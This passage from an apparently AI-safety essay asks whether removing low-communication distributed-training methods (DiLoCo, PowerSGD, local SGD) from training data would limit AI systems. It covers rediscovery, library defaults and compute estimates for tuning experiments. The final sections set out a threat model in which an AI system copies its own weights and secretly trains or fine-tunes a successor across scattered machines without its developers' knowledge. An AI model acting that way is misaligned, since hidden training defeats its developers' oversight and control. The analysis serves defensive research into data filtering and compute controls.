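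Even with this boundary, a system could work out the excluded material from neighbouring subjects. Anyone who knows gradient descent can derive data-parallel training in two lines. Mangasarian and Solodov presented their averaging method as a result about minimizing functions, and Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis covered gradient steps with delayed information in a survey of parallel iterative methods. To prevent this, developers would have to remove much of optimization theory, which engineers also need for scheduling, control and design.

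The system would also learn something from its tasks. Kumar and Garrabrant observe that even an abstract puzzle contains some information about the people who set it. Suppose a user asks the system to speed up a program in which four machines average long lists of numbers every second, and adds that small errors in the average are acceptable. A capable system could infer a lot about the program's purpose from that request.

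### Using a method without understanding it

PyTorch includes ready-made functions for local SGD and PowerSGD, and torchft, a companion library for fault tolerance, has one for DiLoCo. An engineer can call them without knowing why they work. But their default settings and documentation can also include experimental findings, which a filter aimed at research papers would miss. For example, PyTorch's PowerSGD function turns on error feedback by default, and its documentation suggests leaving gradients uncompressed for about the first tenth of the run, because inaccurate gradients early on can do lasting harm.

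Tuning rules can be stated just as briefly. Charles and colleagues needed a very large number of training runs to learn that the best outer learning rate doesn't change as models grow, but a user can apply the finding after reading one line.

Experiments by O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a restricted system could make good use of such a line. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions about the removed subject and gave the models a short passage containing each answer. The filtered models and the unfiltered one all performed well. A restricted system with a manual or a search engine could probably follow the instructions for DiLoCo.

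The comparison is limited because finding an answer in a passage is easier than tuning a training run, and a manual covers only the situations its writers expected. When the loss of Covenant-72B stopped improving, the team lowered the outer learning rate mid-run. A system that knew only default settings would have had little basis for that decision. Packaged software would therefore help such a system repeat known methods much more than improve them. This is only partly reassuring for someone worried about AI systems building stronger successors, because a known method and more chips may be enough to train a better model.

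Developers could remove the documentation, but the default values would remain in the code. They could also run the software as a separate service, where the system submits a job and people choose the settings. O'Brien and colleagues tested another remedy, circuit breaking, which is further training that disrupts a model's internal processing of a subject. It stopped models from using the passages they received, but no defence they tested held when an attacker both retrained the model and supplied the passages. A system that could not process text about machine learning would also be poor at maintaining training software, and that maintenance was the reason for keeping the tools.

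### Whether the system could rediscover the rest

*On excluding dangerous information from training* notes that a model that lacks a piece of knowledge must either be able to look it up or be strong enough to invent it. A system that knows optimization well could invent a fair amount of distributed training, including local SGD, error feedback and the stability limit for late gradients.

The tuning rules depend on measurements that show which assumptions hold for real language models, and a restricted system would lack those measurements however good it was at proofs.

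If the system were allowed to run experiments, it could learn these things with fairly little compute. For example, the search for DiLoCo's settings needs 400 runs at each model size. The smallest model in the study by Charles and colleagues has 35 million weights, so it would train on about 700 million tokens. At the speed Avesani and colleagues measured for GPT-2, adjusted for size, one run would take half an hour on a single L40S, and all 400 would take about eight days. One chip is enough because it can compute each worker's steps in turn, and the search needs only the final losses.

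Results from a model this small may not carry over to large ones. The best outer learning rate stops depending on model size only above about 335 million weights. At that size, the same search would take about 770 days on one chip, or eight days on a hundred. These estimates assume that every run uses the chip equally well, but a company that trains language models could easily supply a hundred chips for somewhat longer than a week.

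To start a search, the system would also need a working language model, suitable text, and candidate optimizers such as AdamW and Nesterov momentum. Without any knowledge of machine learning, it would have to invent all of these first, which is a far bigger task than tuning DiLoCo. The risk becomes serious when someone gives the system a complete training program and asks it to make the program run over slow links. The program supplies everything the system lacked, so the system can then improve the settings by ordinary trial and error.

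Developers could respond by controlling what the system runs as well as what it knows. Hundreds of training jobs leave a clear record of which chips were busy and for how long, but a system's reasoning about optimization leaves no such record. A system that could write training code but not run it would still depend on people for measurements.

### What the restriction would be worth

Withholding these methods would arguably matter little. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, distinguishes limited forms of self-improvement, such as a model revising its own answers, from an open-ended process in which improvements build on earlier ones. A model can revise its answers without any training, so only the more ambitious kinds would need large-scale distributed training. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that a change to one component need not improve a system's general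 ability to do research. The strongest form of self-improvement would require AI systems to do much of the work of generating, testing and implementing successive advances.

Methods that reduce communication contribute little to most machine-learning research. DiLoCo's reductions in loss have been tiny, so in a data centre with fast links, an AI system that knew the method would have little advantage over one that did not. Choosing training text, designing networks and working out why an experiment failed probably matter far more. A developer who removed the literature on DiLoCo but kept everything on those subjects would lose some useful computing knowledge and gain very little safety.

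A broader restriction on machine learning could achieve more, and its value depends on how much AI research AI systems can already do. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had seen no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. It also judged that its model Claude Mythos 5.1 was not close to replacing its researchers and engineers, especially senior ones. These are high thresholds, and AI systems could do a large part of a company's research without meeting either. Anthropic had already considered the risk of speeding up other developers serious enough to block requests in June.

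The broader restriction would also hinder safety research, because a system that doesn't know machine learning could not help researchers find flaws in other AI systems. The system might also lose general ability if machine-learning papers are valuable training text. *The case for removing AI alignment and ML from the training dataset* considers both objections. It predicts that the loss of general ability would be small, and proposes that developers first train a model without this material, check that it is safe, and only then teach a specialized version about alignment research.

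The communication methods themselves could matter a great deal in one situation, where an AI system tries to train a successor without its developers' knowledge. The system would be unlikely to have a large data centre to itself, but it might gain access to machines in many places, connected by ordinary links. Douillard and colleagues estimate that their low-communication method can be over a hundred times as fast as data-parallel training over such links. For larger models, a speedup of that size could determine whether the attempt is practical.

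The system would still need many chips, and even the largest training runs over the internet have used far less computing than the training of leading models. But fine-tuning an existing model takes much less computing than training a new one, so a system with a copy of its own weights could do more with the same machines. Removing only the approximating methods from the system's knowledge would do little to slow AI research in a well-equipped laboratory, but it would make this kind of hidden training harder, at least until the system found a manual explaining those methods.
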